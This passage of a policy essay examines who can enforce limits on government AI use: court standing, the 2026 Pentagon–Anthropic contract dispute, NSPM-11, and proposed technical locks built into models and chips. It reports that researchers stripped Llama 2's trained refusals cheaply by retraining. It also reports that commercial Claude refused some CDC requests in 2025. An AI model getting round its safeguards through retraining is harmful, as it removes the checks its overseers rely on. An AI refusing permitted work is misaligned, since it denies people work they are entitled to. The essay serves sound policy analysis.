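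Critics doubt that the new institutions deserve the credit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, and moved mainly with wars. The political scientist David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, whose supporters included many of its creditors, controlled Parliament. If Stasavage is right, an independent Parliament protected lenders only while enough of its members wanted them repaid. Likewise, a keyholder for a limit on AI has to be independent of the government and also want the limit kept.

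### What a judge could enforce

Judges are independent in many countries, but they can act only when someone brings a case. American federal courts also require the person who sues to show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

Police use of AI often meets that test. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement the city agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. In Britain, Ed Bridges sued after police face-recognition cameras in Cardiff scanned crowds he was in. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force wrote a narrower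 policy and resumed using the cameras.

Surveillance by intelligence agencies is harder to challenge because its targets seldom know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls. Even someone with proof may lose if the government persuades a judge that the case would expose state secrets. The special court that oversees Section 702 sees classified material, but it usually hears only from the government.

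Military force is even harder for courts to review. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owner sued, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not decide whether the strike was justified. In 2017 the same court dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike. A claim that an officer approved a strike with too little human judgment would probably fail for the same reason.

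| Limit | Who could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of face recognition | Someone police scanned or arrested | Police may not disclose that they used it |
| Mass surveillance | Someone who can prove the agencies watched them | The proof is usually secret |
| Human judgment over strikes | Survivors and relatives, mostly foreigners abroad | Judges leave military targeting to the president |
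| Human control of nuclear launch | Nobody in time | The harm comes within minutes |
| Terms in a supplier's contract | The supplier | The government can end the contract |

A limit set in a memorandum such as NSPM-11 gives nobody rights to enforce in court. Congress can include a right to sue in a statute, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that someone who has suffered no concrete harm still cannot sue in federal court.

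Courts can most easily enforce limits in cases that would reach them anyway. Someone ordered deported can already ask a federal appeals court to review the order. If a statute barred software from making the final decision, that person could argue in the appeal that the government had broken the law. Biden's framework contained such a rule, but it was much weaker because it was in a presidential memorandum, not a statute.

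### The Anthropic dispute

Unlike a judge, a supplier knows what its product can do and can refuse to sell it without waiting for anyone to sue. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the main test so far of whether a supplier's refusal can limit a state's use of AI.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

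That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

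Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage government systems. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

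Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war on Iran began the following day. Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day the formal designation reached Anthropic, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

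Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June.

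On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the San Francisco case. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply-chain risk under the first law. The Pentagon justified the label solely with a four-page memorandum citing fears of hidden "backdoors". But Anthropic cannot change Claude or shut it down once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it.

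The appeals court ruled the other way under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two judges in the majority, both Trump appointees, had stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

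The courts applied different laws and emphasized different dangers. Lin asked mainly whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and the evidence was that it could not. The appeals majority was also concerned that a model might fail because of how its maker had trained it. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Pentagon used a different version, and Anthropic's two restrictions were contract clauses, which cannot make a model stop working.

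Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling still stood. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

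Even if Anthropic won completely, the government would not have to obey the two restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. The courts are deciding whether it may also punish a company it has stopped buying from.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part it published allowed all lawful uses and barred its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety systems in place, and it later added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater".

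The clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract gives outsiders little protection, because it depends on a policy that the Pentagon writes. The current directive does not require a person to approve each target. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, OpenAI's restriction would loosen too, without any change to the contract. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly also accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

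A supplier's refusal binds the state only if every other good supplier also refuses. Suppose five companies could do the job and each has a 0.7 chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Competition probably lowers that chance, since each company knows that a rival would get the contract if it refused. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

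Replacing the best supplier can still be difficult. Within weeks of the ban, Anthropic was discussing its new model, Mythos, with senior officials, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. In the condition for keeping a limit, K was low for a chatbot that several companies could supply and higher for a model no other company could match.

### NSPM-11 and the suppliers

In June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum that also cancelled Biden's limits, requires national security agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system their staff depend on. It also orders them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors.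 Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Agencies may end these contracts "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the order as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text names no company, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "no question whatsoever" that the order came from the Anthropic dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). Freedberg noted that the exceptions would let the National Security Agency keep using Mythos.

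Trump also told agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors. This protects them from depending on one company, a risk that critics of earlier policy were right to raise, but it also makes it easier to replace any company that objects.

In a further order on 20 November 2026, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their dealings with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. This would make it harder for Congress to learn from a company that an agency was using its model in a forbidden way.

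### Should a company hold the key?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company's principles can change with its owners or its need for money. The Pentagon also worries about having to ask Anthropic's permission during a missile attack. According to its negotiator, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's restrictions.

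Anthropic replied that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe is not commanding anyone. Engineers also often know better than their customers where a product fails.

The democratic argument is strong against a company that could switch off a weapon during a war, but weaker against a clause the Pentagon accepted in a contract and could have avoided by buying elsewhere. A government that dislikes private limits would have a better remedy in legislation, such as the statute the Senate committee drafted in June, which would let elected legislators decide.

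Punishing the company also affects what other states believe. The United States has publicly endorsed human responsibility for military AI several times. But if a US company can lose billions of dollars in business for asking that the contract forbid autonomous killing, a foreign government may reasonably conclude that the Pentagon wants to keep that option open. The Pentagon may have objected only to a company setting the limit, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

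However, Anthropic's restrictions would have reassured foreign governments less than the dispute suggests. The ban on surveillance protected only Americans. The ban on autonomous warfare rested largely on what today's models can do reliably, so Anthropic might have lifted it as models improved. And Anthropic was not really beyond the government's control, because the government could threaten it with the Defense Production Act. A foreign supplier would be more independent, but no great power would let one decide how it fights.

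### Locks built into the technology

Some researchers want to build the limit into the AI itself, or into its hardware, so that it doesn't depend on people refusing to break it. Patell and Guest discuss several such mechanisms as ways to make an American promise of restraint believable. Similar mechanisms could support narrower limits.

| Device | What it would prevent | Who could remove it | Maturity |
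|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules in a model's specification | An AI helping to subjugate another country | The developer, or anyone able to retrain the model | Developers already write specifications, but models do not follow them reliably |
| Treaty-following AI | An AI carrying out an order that breaks a named treaty | The same people | A research proposal with the same weaknesses |
| Restrictions built into chips | Systems with forbidden capabilities | Whoever can tamper with the chips or obtain others | Possibly several years of development |
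| Assets in escrow | Nothing directly, but a breach forfeits the assets | The holder, or a state strong enough to take them back | Speculative and far outside current policy |
| Weapons that fire only under set conditions | Use outside an area, or before an enemy attacks | The armed forces that own them | Location limits are fairly simple, but detecting an attack reliably is unsolved |

A model specification describes how a developer wants its AI to behave, and the developer trains its models to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. The government could make the rule harder to drop by requiring a public process for changes, auditing any removal and restricting access to versions of the model without it. They think even a rule that officials could get around would be a signal,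 though a weak one.

Treaty-following AI goes further by making the model refuse orders that would break a particular treaty. But someone has to decide what the treaty means. Sofaer and Nunn disagreed about whether the ABM Treaty covered lasers, and a model would have to adopt one reading. A government that controlled the model's training could teach it the reading that suited the government, and the model would apply that reading to every order without any official having to defend it in public.

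Chip restrictions would enforce limits through the hardware that runs AI. One problem is that a generally capable system can help design weapons without having any obviously dangerous ability of its own. The United States already locks its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing them without authorization. But as Patell and Guest note, these locks stop an individual officer or a thief, not the military as a whole. The government has good reason to maintain them, but it might later want to remove a lock on its own conduct.

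In escrow, a third party holds assets that the state loses if it breaks its word. The assets would have to be worth at least 880 to the state in the earlier example, which would gain 1,000 from a breach and expects a punishment of 120. If the state got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep a large number of its AI chips in a country where it has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely while it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not.

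Money or computing power might stop deterring a state as AI made it richer, so Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts, which would stay scarce. A dominant state might also take its assets back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its victim.

Penalties can also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint by one participant would restore UN sanctions after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Patell and Guest imagine a technical version that would cut power to a state's own military data centres if that state struck first. Commanders would have good reason to worry that an enemy could fake the signal that triggers the cutoff.

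Location limits look more practical for ordinary military AI than limits that depend on detecting an enemy attack. Either side can fool a system that detects attacks, whereas a location limit requires only that the weapon track its own position. Such a limit could keep autonomous drones over open sea, but their owner could still change the boundary, so others would need a way to detect the change.

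### Secret systems and retraining

These locks would reassure a foreign government only if it believed the state had no secret AI systems without them. Proving that might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country to rule out hidden data centres.

Secrecy can also keep a state's own legislators from checking whether it respects its limits. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes. For some of these, the defence secretary can limit briefings to the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each relevant committee. For covert action, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. Patell and Guest propose barring the most restricted status for weapons derived from AI and tightening the rules on covert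 action, which would at least inform more people in Congress.

Whoever holds a copy of a model can retrain it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the trained refusals from several versions of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 each. A defence ministry with its own copy could easily do the same after inspectors had left.

A company that keeps the model on its own servers can stop the customer from retraining it. NSPM-11 makes that arrangement less attractive to the agencies, because a company that runs a system can usually block its use too. If governments insist on holding models themselves, trained refusals will mostly restrain careless or disobedient officials and do little to restrain the government.

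### Successors and bad rules

A lock on one system doesn't restrict the next. Developers already use AI to help build new AI, so a locked system might refuse to help with any successor that lacks the same rule. But every generation would have to pass the rule on intact, and small risks add up, as with repeated renewal votes. Engineers can't currently guarantee even a 0.95 chance of success each time, which would leave only a 0.60 chance after ten generations.

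A rule that lasted could be worse than one that failed, because people can correct a dangerous fault in an AI system only if they can still change its goals, and a permanent lock would deliberately prevent that. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. For example, a government might train its AI systems, and every successor to them, to protect the ruling party.

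States could avoid this by requiring more than one party's consent to change a lock. When the United States stationed Thor nuclear missiles in Britain between 1959 and 1963, a launch needed an American officer and a British officer to turn separate keys. Neither government could launch the missiles alone, but together they could launch them or end the arrangement. Two rivals could in principle share control over changes to an AI system's rules in the same way. Britain and the United States were allies, though, and few governments would give an enemy a veto that might keep them from using their weapons during a war.
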